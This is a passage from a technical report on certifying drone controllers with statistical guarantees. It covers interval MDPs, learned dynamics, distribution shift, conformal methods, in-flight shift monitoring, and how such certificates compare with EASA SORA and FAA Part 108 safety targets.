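| Gust sample (m/s) | Landing velocity over all masses (m/s) | Certainly in the region | Possibly in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 | −2.1 to −1.1 | no | no |
| −0.4 | −0.9 to 0.1 | yes | yes |
| 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 | yes | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.2 to 1.2 | no | yes |
| 1.3 | 0.8 to 1.8 | no | yes |

The lower bound on the landing probability uses the two samples that certainly land in the region, and the upper bound uses the four that possibly do. Badings and colleagues calculate the lower bound with the scenario approach and the upper bound with Hoeffding's inequality. For 5,000 samples in the same proportions, and a 0.01 risk of error for each bound, the interval is about 0.37 to 0.82. Even with unlimited samples, it would still run from 0.40 to 0.80. To narrow it further, the engineer has to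 weigh the parcel or, in some cases, use a finer grid.

The rest of the method is the interval MDP calculation from an earlier section. The method is cautious in two ways. The boxes allow for every permitted input, not just the one the controller will apply. The worst-case calculation also allows the mass to change from step to step, so the drone can be heavy when it brakes and light when it accelerates.

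The proof appears to undercount the intervals. The starting cell has no effect on where the drone lands when the mass is known, but it does here because the error from air drag depends on the velocity. The proof still includes only one interval for each action and landing cell. For a grid of 480 cells with one action per cell, that makes about 230,000 intervals, when up to 111 million may be needed. Correcting the count would increase the Hoeffding margin only slightly, from 0.020 to 0.024 with 20,000 samples and 95% overall confidence.

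### Controllers that ignored the mass

Badings and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that had to reach position 8 within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10. They used 480 cells and 20,000 noise samples, and made the noise almost zero so that any failures would come from the mass. For comparison, they also computed controllers that assumed a mass of exactly 1 kg. They simulated flights with other masses and checked, for each starting state, whether the success rate was at least as high as the certified bound.

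At the edge of the permitted range of masses, all the bounds that allowed for the unknown mass held, while those that ignored it were false for 6% of starting states. In simulated flights at 0.75 kg, the drone whose controller ignored the unknown mass left the safe set, while the drone whose controller allowed for it reached its goal. The bounds that allowed for the unknown mass also held for masses well outside the range, which suggests that they were quite conservative. A second test, with an unknown spring coefficient as well as an unknown mass, gave similar results. Both tests had almost no noise, so they don't show how much the guarantee would weaken in strong gusts.

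Allowing for unknown parameters makes the model larger. In a heating problem with uncertain radiator power, the number of transitions for the largest grid grew from 52 million to 82 million, and the running time rose from five minutes to eight.

The method can also include an unknown disturbance that has no probability distribution but stays within a known limit. Badings and colleagues used this to model each room of a five-room building separately, treating heat from neighbouring rooms as the disturbance. Modelling even two rooms together exceeded the computer's memory. They suggest handling nonlinear motion the same way, by using a linear model and treating its error as a disturbance with a known limit.

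### Learning the motion from data

Sometimes the engineer does not know the equations at all, and so has no parameters to put ranges on. A computer can then learn from observed transitions, each with a state, an input and the next state. But a guarantee has to cover every state, including those missing from the data.

The usual solution is to assume a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast the motion can change between nearby states. If the constant is L, two drones that start a distance d apart and receive the same input and the same gust end up at most L × d apart.

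The table compares three methods from 2025. The first two build interval MDPs, and the third fits a barrier function.

| Method | What the engineer must know | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues, nonlinear motion | A Lipschitz constant, and that the noise is simply added to the motion | 11.5 million noise-free transitions and 10,000 noise samples for a two-variable car | Certified success of 0.572 from one starting point |
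| Nazeri and colleagues, unknown motion | Lipschitz constants for the state and the input | 200 million noisy transitions for a similar car | Useful guarantees, but only after dividing each cell into pieces |
| Lavaei | Which polynomial terms may appear in the equations, and limits on the noise's mean and covariance | Repeated runs with the same starting state and inputs | Safety guarantees for three simulated systems |

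The first method requires observing the motion without noise, which is possible in a simulator but not with a drone outdoors. It also depends heavily on the number of noise samples. When the number of samples was reduced from 10,000 to 1,000, the certified success probability fell from 0.572 to 0.016 for the car and from 0.761 to 0.343 for a pendulum.

The second method needs only noisy transitions. It draws an area around each observed landing point, large enough to contain the landing points from every other state in the same piece of the grid. Shifting the car's current position shifts its next position by the same distance, so L = 1 and the area is at least as wide as the piece. If the piece is a whole cell, the area cannot fit inside a landing cell, so every lower bound is zero. This is why Nazeri and colleagues obtained no useful guarantee with undivided cells. Dividing each cell into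 nine pieces makes the area between one-third and two-thirds of a cell wide.

This approach needs far too much data for a full drone model. The car's two variables require 36 × 36 = 1,296 pieces, while six variables at the same resolution would require about 2.2 billion. With the same 121 inputs and the same number of observations for each, the total would be about 340 trillion transitions, which would take more than ten million years of flying to collect at one per second.

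### Whether data can establish the constant

If the assumed Lipschitz constant is too small, the areas around the landing points are too small too, and the guarantee fails. Suppose all observations start from the centre of a piece 0.5 m wide, so other starting states are up to 0.25 m away. The engineer assumes L = 1, but the true value is 3. The method then allows for a difference of 0.25 m in the landing point, but the actual difference could be 0.75 m.

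If 1,275 observed landing points all lie 0.5 m from an obstacle, the method counts every one as safe. With an interval risk of 0.01, the lower bound on the probability of a safe landing is 0.996. But a drone that starts near the edge of the piece might hit the obstacle every time. More samples only make the false bound look more certain, as they do when the mass is wrong. The margins in the DARSY tool also depend on a valid limit.

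Data alone can give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L, but cannot rule out a larger value. If two noise-free motions start 0.1 m apart and end 0.2 m apart, L must be at least 2. But the motion might change much more sharply somewhere between the observed states, for example where a drone leaves the shelter of a building.

An engineer can get an upper limit on L by assuming that the motion is also smooth. In one dimension, if the slope changes by at most M per metre and the observations are h metres apart, L is at most the largest observed slope plus M × h. For M = 4 and h = 0.05, M × h is 0.2. The engineer then has to justify M instead of L. Nazeri and colleagues note that methods for estimating the constant L from observations need additional smoothness assumptions.

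Noise makes the estimate harder. If two starting points are 0.01 m apart and each landing point has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the noise alone typically produces an apparent slope of about 14. Using such a large constant would keep the guarantee valid but make the areas too wide to be useful.

It is often better to derive a Lipschitz constant from physics. Suppose the controller assumes that the drone weighs 1 kg, but it may weigh as little as 0.75 kg. Commanding an extra 1 m/s² of acceleration then changes the drone's velocity by at most 1.33 m/s in one second, which gives a Lipschitz constant for the input without any flight data. In a model with rigid collisions, however, no finite constant exists, because two drones that start in almost the same state can end up moving in opposite directions if only one hits a wall.

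If the constant is a statistical estimate, the chance that it is wrong also counts towards α. A 95% certificate based on a constant with 99% confidence has an overall confidence of only 94%.

### A list of possible terms

Lavaei avoids needing the Lipschitz constant by assuming that the equations are polynomials built from a known list of terms. The coefficients are unknown, but there are only finitely many, so observations in one place also help predict the motion elsewhere. The method uses averages over repeated runs to find a controller and a barrier function together. In one example, no controller was safe against every bounded disturbance, but the method found a controller with a probabilistic safety guarantee.

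The guarantee can fail if the list leaves out a term. Suppose air drag slows a drone moving at v m/s by 0.05v² m/s per step, but the list contains only v. A linear model that matches the drag at 2 m/s predicts a loss of 1 m/s per step at 10 m/s, but the true loss is 5 m/s. Lavaei recommends a long list, which can include every polynomial term up to a chosen degree.

The method also needs an upper limit on the noise's covariance. Lavaei suggests estimating the covariance from repeated runs and adding a margin for statistical error. But without further assumptions about the noise, no finite sample can establish such a limit. If one gust in 1,000 is 30 times the usual standard deviation, these gusts nearly double the variance, yet there is a 61% chance that 500 samples include none of them.

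### Environments drawn at random

Taking the worst case over a range gives the rarest conditions as much weight as the most common ones. If conditions vary from day to day, an engineer can sample days instead. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker do this in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* for a simulated drone whose chance of drifting off course depends on unknown weather parameters. Each *environment* is one setting of these parameters, drawn from an unknown distribution.

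There are two layers of uncertainty, because the engineer sees only some of the possible environments and can only estimate the drone's success probability in each one. The method works as follows:

1. Use 300 sampled environments to design a controller.
2. In each of 300 other environments, use recorded runs to build an interval MDP and calculate a lower bound on the controller's success probability. Each bound has at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong.
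3. Take the smallest of these 300 bounds as the certified success probability.
4. Bound the chance ε that the controller's success probability in a new environment is lower than that.

If the engineer knew the 300 success probabilities exactly, the formula for trials without a failure would give ε = 0.015 at 99% confidence. Since the engineer only has estimates, some of the lower bounds on the probabilities may be too high. The chance that all 300 bounds are correct might be only 97%, which is too low for a 99% guarantee.

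Schnitzer and colleagues therefore require only K of the N bounds to be correct. If at most one is wrong, the smallest bound is no higher than the second-smallest true success probability. The scenario formula for discarded samples covers this case:

B(N − K, N, ε) = α − (chance that more than N − K bounds are wrong)

For N = 300, K = 299 and α = 0.01, the probability on the right-hand side is about 0.0004, and the solution is ε = 0.022. Allowing two wrong bounds instead of one gives 0.028. The paper reports 0.027, which is slightly more conservative than necessary.

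With up to a million simulated runs in each environment, the certified success probability was 0.710, and the lowest true probability in the 300 environments was 0.711. If each environment represents a day, the guarantee means that, with 99% confidence, the drone has at least a 71% chance of success per flight on at least 97.3% of days. In a test on 1,000 new environments, the controller's success probability was below 0.710 in 0.3% of them.

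The two-layer guarantee limits how common very bad days are, but not how bad they can be. A count of successful flights across all days bounds only an average. The engineer can also certify a higher success probability on fewer days by ignoring the worst environments. Ignoring the five worst raises ε to 0.052, and ignoring the ten worst raises it to 0.075.

In the second step of the proof, Schnitzer and colleagues use the Wilson score interval, which relies on a bell-curve approximation and can understate the risk of error. Dividing a total risk of 0.01% among the drone model's 86,912 transitions allows each interval a risk of about one in a billion of missing the true probability. For a transition that occurs once on average in the data, the actual risk is about one in 100,000. Clopper–Pearson intervals would avoid this problem. The engineer must also know in advance which transitions are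 possible.

Counting successful flights in each environment would avoid both problems, because it needs no model of the drone. If the drone made 180 independent flights on each of 300 randomly chosen days, 54,000 in total, and none failed, the same theorem would guarantee a success rate of at least 95% on 97.8% of days, with 99% confidence.

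## Allowing for noise that changes after certification

The noise may change after a robot is certified, for example when a new building goes up beside its route. A difference between the sampled noise and the noise in operation is called a *distribution shift*. Badings and colleagues question the assumption of a fixed noise distribution, but they leave open how much of their guarantee still holds if the distribution moves by a limited distance. Most later methods keep the assumption. Nazeri and colleagues name i.i.d. noise as a main limitation of their method for nonlinear motion, and the barrier functions that Wu and colleagues published in March 2026 also need disturbances from one fixed distribution.

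### What a small shift can cost

The *total variation distance* t between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

t = max over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

If t = 0.01 and strong gusts had a 5% chance in the sampled wind, their chance in the new wind is between 4% and 6%. The chance of any other event also changes by at most one percentage point.

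To see the effect on a mission, imagine two drones with the same controller and starting point, one in the old wind and one in the new. A standard result in probability theory lets us draw their gusts in pairs so that the two gusts at each step are identical with probability 1 − t, while each drone still gets gusts from its own distribution. The drones follow the same path for as long as their gusts match. By the union bound, the chance of a mismatch in K steps is at most Kt, so

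success probability in the new wind ≥ η − Kt

For a certified probability of 0.75, a shift of t = 0.01 and 64 steps, this gives a bound of 0.75 − 0.64 = 0.11. Using the actual chance that all 64 pairs match, 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.526, raises the bound to 0.75 − (1 − 0.526) = 0.276.

The drop in success probability can come fairly close to this bound. Suppose the drone fails only when it meets a fatal gust, and it has a 0.45% chance of this at each step, which gives the certified 0.75. If the shift raises that chance to 1.45%, the success probability falls to 0.39.

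Many other shifts of the same size do little harm, because total variation measures how much probability has moved but not how far. If Gaussian gusts become 2% stronger, t is about 0.01, although the drone's success rate would probably barely change. If they become 10% stronger, t is about 0.046, and the simple bound is below zero after 64 steps.

An engineer can often lose less of the guaranteed probability by including the shift in robust value iteration. The worst-case calculation for every cell then also moves a probability of t from the best outcome to the worst. In the earlier example with an obstacle, a recoverable cell and a goal, the worst-case success probability was 0.75, and moving 0.01 from the goal to the obstacle lowers it to 0.74. The computer can then choose routes on which this move reduces the success probability less. This answers the question Badings and colleagues left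 open, but only if somebody can supply a value for t.

### Measuring how far the gusts move

An *ambiguity set* is a set of distributions near the sampled one, and the guarantee must hold for all of them. Many recent papers define "near" by the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other:

W(P, Q) = min over all pairings of the average of |w − w′|

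The Wasserstein distance between two gust distributions P and Q is the average difference in speed between gusts w from P and gusts w′ from Q, when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. The distance is 0.05 m/s if 100 equally likely gusts all become 0.05 m/s stronger, or if one becomes 5 m/s stronger and the other 99 stay the same. The distributions within a distance ρ of the sampled one form a *Wasserstein ball* with radius ρ.

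This distance works well with safety margins. Suppose a controller that can handle a gust can still handle it after a change of up to 1 m/s. A shift can then make a harmless gust harmful only by changing it by more than 1 m/s. If the average change is at most 0.05 m/s, this can happen to at most 5% of gusts.

Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, apply the same reasoning to whole trajectories. They fit a region for each time step and count how many sampled trajectories would leave the regions if something displaced them by up to R. From this count they calculate a failure allowance ε for the original distribution. If the distribution of trajectories then shifts by at most μ, the chance that a new one leaves the regions is at most

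ε + μ/R

Gusts within a trajectory may depend on each other, and the extra term is not multiplied by the number of steps. In simulations of a two-variable system over 25 steps, Pantazis and Chong made the noise about 5% stronger, moved its mean slightly and changed the starting states by similar amounts. All measured failure rates stayed below the bounds. But they put μ at up to 0.0243 for this modest shift. To keep the extra term below five percentage points, R would have to be about 0.49, or 29 times the standard deviation of the noise at one step.

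### Wasserstein balls in a finite model

Gracia, Boskos and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty*, build the ball into a grid model similar to an interval MDP. In the worst case, probability moves from good cells to bad ones at each step, but the amount moved times the average distance can't exceed the radius. For example, if an obstacle is 0.5 m from the landing cell and the radius is 0.02 m, at most 4% of the probability can move into the obstacle. Distance is measured between the nearest points of two cells, so moves between touching cells don't count toward the limit. Smaller cells reduce the resulting loss of precision.

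The worst case allows the noise distribution to change at every step within the ball. The guarantee therefore also covers wind that drifts during a flight, provided that the distribution of each gust, given everything before it, stays in the ball.

In their experiments, Gracia and colleagues used a version of the distance that takes the square root of the average squared movement, which gives long moves more weight. In one test, they steered a simulated vehicle across a square with sides of length 1, divided into 1,600 cells, in at most 40 steps. The table shows the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the success probability, averaged over all cells.

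| How the model represents the ball | Radius | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| One travel budget for all landing cells | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| One travel budget for all landing cells | 0.010 | 0.18 |
| One travel budget for all landing cells | 0.015 | 0.33 |
| A separate interval for each landing cell | 0.005 | 0.83 |

Each cell is 0.025 wide, so a radius of little more than half a cell leaves a gap of a third. The interval MDP in the last row does much worse because each interval allows for the whole travel budget, as if it could be used in full on every cell at once. Using one shared budget takes more computation. With the smallest radius, the new algorithm took 76 seconds, compared with about four seconds for the interval MDP and ten hours for a standard solver on the shared-budget model. The ball was centred on only ten noise samples and its radius was a tuning parameter, so the figures in the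 table have no stated confidence.

Another experiment tested distribution shift directly. The original noise was Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in each of two variables. The ball around it had a radius of 0.0127, which is large enough to include Gaussian noise with 1.7 times the variance, or gusts about 30% stronger. The average gap was 0.13 for a mission without a time limit. The total variation distance between the original noise and this stronger noise is about 0.19, so the bound η − Kt would fall below zero within six steps.

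### Choosing the radius

Data can justify the part of the radius that covers sampling error. Gracia, Boskos and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances*, use a formula which, for the plain average distance, is

ρ = g + φ √(2d ln(1/α) / N)

Here d is the number of noise variables, and φ is the width of the range of possible gusts, which the engineer must know. The term g bounds the average distance between a sample of size N and the distribution that produced it, and the second term allows for an unlucky sample. With confidence 1 − α, the ball contains that distribution.

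Suppose there is one noise variable, gusts lie between −2 and 2 m/s, N = 3,200 and α = 0.001. Then g is at most 0.035, the second term is 0.263, and the radius is about 0.30 m/s, which is large compared with the standard deviation of 0.4 m/s in the earlier gust example. With 100 times as many samples, the radius would be 0.03 m/s. The radius is much harder to shrink when there are more noise variables. With six, g shrinks roughly as N^(−1/6), so halving g takes 64 times as much data.

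In a test on a simulated pendulum in random wind, 10,000 samples gave a ball of radius 0.177 and an average gap of 0.744 between the bounds. With a million samples, the radius was 0.018 and the gap was practically zero. The risk α was 10⁻⁹ in both cases and did not depend on the number of cells in the grid, which was 40,000. If the ball contains the true distribution, the millions of intervals derived from the ball cover every transition probability, so the proof needs no union bound over them.

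This approach requires a lot of data. *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances*, a later paper from largely the same group, returns to bounding individual transition probabilities and reports needing up to 1,000 times fewer samples. But it assumes a fixed noise distribution and does not allow for a shift.

The formula for ρ makes the same assumption. It says how far a sample may lie from the distribution that produced it, and this distance goes to zero as N grows. The distance between this year's wind and next year's does not. An engineer who wants to cover both needs a larger ball:

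ρ = ρ_sample + ρ_shift

If ρ_shift is 0.10 m/s in the example, 3,200 samples give a total radius of 0.40 m/s. A million samples reduce it to about 0.12 m/s, and no amount of data from the old wind brings it below 0.10 m/s.

*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) handles sampling error and the difference between training and deployment separately, using a PAC-Bayes bound for the first and a Wasserstein penalty for the second. Outside robotics, *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) uses a single ball of distributions for both, and its protection holds when the future distribution lies inside that ball. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) notes that provable guarantees are extremely hard to give without some connection between the old and new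 distributions.

Past data can help set ρ_shift, up to a point. An engineer could pick 59 days at random and measure how far each day's gusts lay from the pooled sample. If the largest distance was 0.10 m/s, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of days exceed it, ignoring the error in measuring each day. But this again assumes a fixed distribution, now of days instead of gusts. Logs from before a tower was built don't include the turbulence it causes. Someone still has to judge how much the buildings, the climate or the drone could change the noise, perhaps using a wind-flow simulation or a physical limit.

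### Conformal methods that reweight or adapt

Conformal prediction sets the width of a safety tube from the errors on earlier flights. If the distribution of whole flights shifts by a total variation distance of at most t, the chance of leaving the tube rises by at most t. To keep that chance below 5% when t = 0.03, an engineer can calibrate the tube for 2%. At 95% confidence, this takes 149 flights instead of the 59 needed to calibrate for 5%. Pantazis and Chong point to a 2024 method by Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh that makes a similar correction using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and both corrections need a limit on the shift.

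*Weighted conformal prediction* gives more weight to the calibration flights that most resemble the coming ones. Suppose half the calibration flights took place in windy weather, but 80% of next month's flights will. Each windy flight then gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each calm one 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. One hundred flights weighted this way carry about as much information as 74 equally weighted ones. The method works if the mix of weather changes but flights in each kind of weather go as they did before. It can't help with weather missing from the calibration flights. Like the average form described earlier, its usual guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

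Giving more weight to recent measurements, as Pan and colleagues did, helps when the wind changes slowly, but coverage can still fall short by an amount that depends on how much the wind has changed since those measurements.

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, needs no limit on the shift. After each flight it adjusts the allowance ε_k used for the next tube:

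ε_(k+1) = ε_k + γ(ε − e_k)

Here e_k is 1 if the flight left its tube and 0 if it did not, ε is the target rate, and γ is a small step size. A flight outside the tube makes the next tube wider, and each flight inside makes it slightly narrower. Over T flights, the share that leave their tubes differs from ε by at most

(max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + γ) / (γT)

where ε₁ is the starting allowance. This holds for any sequence of winds. With ε = ε₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the difference is at most 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 flights and about one point after 10,000.

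The guarantee bounds only the long-run average, not the risk on a particular flight. If 5% of flights take place in storms, the drone could leave its tube in every storm and never in calm weather, and the average would still be 5%. The method also learns from flights in which the drone has already left its tube, some of which may have ended in a crash. The bound holds only because the tube can become infinitely wide after many errors, and a drone among buildings would then have to stay on the ground.

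### Noticing a shift in flight

A drone's computer can keep calculating noise samples during flight and test whether they still look like the certified sample. The table shows how many independent samples a test needs for a 90% chance of detecting a change, with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm. The first three changes all have t = 0.01.

| Change in the noise | Readings | Missions of 64 steps |
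|---|---|---|
| Gusts from the left rise from 50% to 51% | 32,500 | 508 |
| Strong gusts rise from 5% to 6% | 6,600 | 103 |
| A new kind of gust appears, with a 1% chance per step | 230 | 4 |
| Strong gusts rise from 5% to 10% | 320 | 5 |

Correlation between gusts would increase these numbers. The table also assumes that the engineer knows the original percentages exactly. If the 5% figure for strong gusts was estimated from 3,200 samples, a rise to 6% is hard to distinguish from an error in the original estimate. Even with unlimited readings in flight, the test would detect the change only a little more than half the time.

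A monitor that checks after every reading has many chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a different test. One option is a running score that starts at 1. To detect a rise from 5% to 6%, the computer multiplies the score by 0.06/0.05 = 1.2 after a strong gust and by 0.94/0.95 after any other reading, and raises an alarm when the score reaches 100. If the share of strong gusts is still 5%, the average score stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the share has risen to 6%, the alarm comes after about 4,600 readings on average.

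Many missions can fail before monitoring detects the change. If the rise from 5% to 6% doubles the mission failure rate from 5% to 10%, about ten of the 103 missions in the table would fail instead of five. A new kind of gust takes far fewer readings to detect, but if it is fatal, the drone has a 47% chance of meeting one on its first mission. The gust that first revealed the change would then also crash the drone. Monitoring is most useful for shifts that show up in ordinary gusts before they cause failures.

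### Fallback controllers and flight rules

An alarm helps only if the drone can then do something safer. A backup controller that takes over after the drone has left the grid cannot weaken the certificate, but one triggered by an alarm can interrupt a flight that would have succeeded. Until the alarm, the drone flies as it would without a monitor, so if the wind hasn't changed since certification, the certified probability falls by at most the chance of a false alarm during a mission. For example, if the certified probability is 0.95 and false alarms occur on 1% of missions, the probability of success is still at least 0.94.

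The original certificate no longer applies once the wind changes, so the fallback needs its own guarantee from every state in which the alarm might sound. A robust barrier function, like the one used earlier for the drone between two walls, can provide this guarantee because it depends only on a limit on gust strength. The main controller has to keep the drone in states where the fallback works, which may rule out narrow passages. Landing at once may be a good fallback over a field but not over a busy road, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

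An operator can also fly only in the sampled conditions. Suppose all the samples come from days with a forecast mean wind below 8 m/s, and the drone flies only on such days. The forecast will sometimes be wrong. If the wind is stronger on 2% of flights and all of those fail, while the rest succeed at least 95% of the time, the overall success rate is at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%.

Such a rule prevents some deliveries, and it covers only what the operator measures or forecasts. A limit on mean wind will not account for a new tower beside the route. The strongest wind in the log can also be a poor choice of limit. If only two of 200 sampled days had winds between 7 and 8 m/s, the pooled certificate supports almost no claim about flights on such days. The operator should set the limit where the samples become sparse, or first collect more samples in strong wind.

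## Comparing a certificate with the safety that drone operations require

A valid certificate may still fall far short of what a regulator requires. The highest success probabilities certified in the earlier sections are about 0.99 per mission, while aviation authorities limit how often a drone may go out of control per hour of flight. To compare the two, an engineer has to put them in the same units and check that the same events count as failures in both.

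### A fleet's failures

Suppose a company makes 1,000 deliveries a day, and each flight takes 15 minutes. The table shows how many failures different success bounds allow on average.

| Certified success per flight | Failures allowed per day | Failures allowed per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 250 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 0.99975 | one every 4 days | 0.001 |
| 0.9999975 | one every 400 days | 0.00001 |

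The last two rows match European limits on loss of control for medium-risk and high-risk flights. A bound of 0.99 is 40 to 4,000 times too weak to meet those limits.

But a failed mission is not always an accident. The drone benchmark allows 64 steps to reach the goal, so a drone that waits out a gust and arrives unharmed at step 70 has failed, as has one that leaves the grid and lands safely in a field. Ten failures in a day might be nine late deliveries and one crash, or ten crashes, and the certified figure would be the same. An engineer can separate crashes from other failures by also bounding the probability that the same controller ever enters an unsafe region. Both calculations can use the same probability intervals, so the second doesn't increase α.

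The accident rate can also be higher than the certified failure rate, because the reach-avoid calculation includes only what is in the model. If the model covers wind but not motor failure, the certified rate leaves out crashes caused by a burned-out motor.

Bad luck with gusts averages out over thousands of flights, but a false certificate is wrong for all of them. If the bound is 0.99 but the true success probability is 0.97, the company has about 30 failures a day instead of 10. Somebody would soon notice that, but an increase in rarer failures takes longer to spot. With 250 flight hours a day, a loss-of-control rate of 0.003 per hour instead of 0.001 means about five losses of control a week instead of two.

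### European targets

The main European method for judging drone flights is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It comes from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation authorities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). It sets these *target levels of safety* for people who have nothing to do with the flight:

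- fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours
- fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours, mainly in uncontrolled airspace
- one mid-air collision per billion flight hours where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart

JARUS chose these values so that drones would endanger bystanders no more than crewed aircraft do. The values are rates per flight hour, so the total harm they allow grows with the hours flown. The company in the example flies about 91,000 hours a year and could meet the ground target with one death every 11 years. A company with 1,000 drones, each flying eight hours a day, could meet it with almost three deaths a year.

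Under SORA, an operator works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and an air risk class from the airspace, instead of proving the death rate directly. Together these classes give a *specific assurance and integrity level* (SAIL) from I to VI. Each level has a maximum rate for loss of control, which EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) gives as 10^(−SAIL) per flight hour. At SAIL III the limit is one loss of control per 1,000 hours. A commenter in an EASA consultation put the death rate at that level at about one per 1,000 losses of control, and multiplying the two rates gives the target of one death per million hours.

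EASA counts a situation as loss of control if its outcome depends largely on luck or if the crew's contingency procedures cannot handle it. An unplanned emergency shutdown counts even if the drone comes down inside its permitted area, but a late delivery does not.

Higher levels require more evidence. In the table, the European column follows EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). The first four figures for test hours come from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methodology*, and the last two come from extending the same rule.

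| SAIL | Loss of control per flight hour, at most | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Evidence about the design in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.1 | 30 | Designer's declaration |
| II | 0.01 | 300 | Designer's declaration |
| III | 0.001 | 3,000 | Designer's declaration, which flight tests can support |
| IV | 0.0001 | 30,000 | Design verification report from EASA |
| V | 0.00001 | 300,000 | Type certificate |
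| VI | 0.000001 | 3 million | Type certificate |

### Where European rules accept statistics

EASA already accepts one kind of statistical certificate. To show that a SAIL III drone is reliable enough, an applicant can fly it for 3,000 hours without losing control. EASA justifies the number with the *rule of three*: if an event does not happen in n trials, its probability is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. This is the formula for trials without a failure, slightly rounded, with each flight hour counted as one trial.

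Like any test that allows no failures, this one rejects some good designs. A drone that loses control once in 10,000 hours, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 74% chance of passing, and one with half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance. Bad designs rarely pass, since a drone with twice the permitted rate has a 0.25% chance.

The applicant must freeze the drone's configuration before testing begins. After a failure, the applicant must find the cause and agree on a remedy with EASA. If the design changes, extra tests may be needed before the earlier hours count again. In extreme cases, the applicant must restart the whole test campaign. The test hours must also cover the conditions in which the drone will operate.

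EASA assumes that the flight hours behave like independent trials with a constant risk, and does not ask applicants to show it. It describes 95% confidence as largely sufficient given the other uncertainties in the process. But 3,000 hours flown by 20 drones at one site in one mild month would provide little evidence about the risk in a winter gale. The official test therefore relies on the same assumption as a run-level certificate and checks it less formally, through the rule that tests must represent the intended operation.

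European and British rules differ above SAIL III. EASA removed a reference to the test-based route at SAIL IV when it adopted the JARUS text, while the UK CAA lists 30,000 hours for that level. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III* reports that EASA has also been developing a route for SAIL III that relies on declarations. An EASA notice in sUAS News' *Means of compliance for the design of UAS operated in SAIL III* (2024) refers applicants who prefer flight tests to their competent authority.

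None of these documents mentions interval MDPs, barrier functions or conformal prediction, but their guidance could allow some use of them. EASA treats flight testing as only one means of compliance and lets applicants propose others. The UK CAA warns that hours of operation are a poor test of software and suggests other analyses, including *model checking*, which automatically examines every possible behaviour of a system model. Solving an interval MDP is a probabilistic form of model checking. An applicant could therefore offer a noise-based certificate as supporting analysis, but would have to persuade the authority of its value case by case.

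### The American rules in December 2026

In the United States, companies that fly drones beyond the pilot's line of sight have relied on waivers. Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to replace these with a general rule. The statute, *Beyond visual line of sight operations for unmanned aircraft systems*, required the FAA's proposal to establish "acceptable levels of risk". The FAA (2025) published the proposal, known as Part 108, that August.

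The final rule is not yet in force. The FAA sent it for White House review on 10 July 2026, and Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that its contents were not public. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still under review on 8 December, a day after Congress's deadline. The discussion below describes the proposed rule, and the final text may differ.

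The proposal relies more on engineering standards than on measured failure rates. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, manufacturers would declare compliance with industry standards accepted by the FAA instead of obtaining a traditional type certificate. Operators with larger fleets, or who fly over denser populations, would also need a safety management system and a risk assessment. A PAC certificate would probably count only if an accepted standard allowed it.

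The FAA has used flight-test evidence before. Its criteria for a Wingcopter delivery drone (FAA, 2022) include durability and reliability testing. A standard from ASTM (2020), an industry standards body, explains how to run such tests for low-risk electric drones. The standard excludes flights over open-air crowds and into known icing. EASA uses the same standard for its test-based route.

Part 108 could also produce better data. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, operators would report their total flight hours, losses of control and certain malfunctions. Analysts could then compare a certified failure rate with the rate observed over millions of flight hours, if operators report failures reliably.

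### Testing for one failure in a million hours

An applicant needs about 3 million failure-free hours to show by testing alone, at 95% confidence, that a drone fails at most once in a million hours. One drone flying day and night would take 342 years. A thousand drones flying eight hours a day would take just over a year, but their design would have to stay the same throughout. To show a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the same fleet would need about a thousand years.

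The confidence level is also a problem because the samples are random, as is the flight. Counting both sources of randomness, the chance that one flight hour ends in failure can be as high as ε + α. With ε at one in a million and α at one in a thousand, nearly all of this total comes from α. These values already require 6.9 million failure-free hours, and reducing α to one in a million raises the requirement to 13.8 million.

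Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot establish such rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli showed that directly testing the software that flies airliners would take far too long. They then considered the obvious alternative, having separate teams write several versions of a program that check each other.

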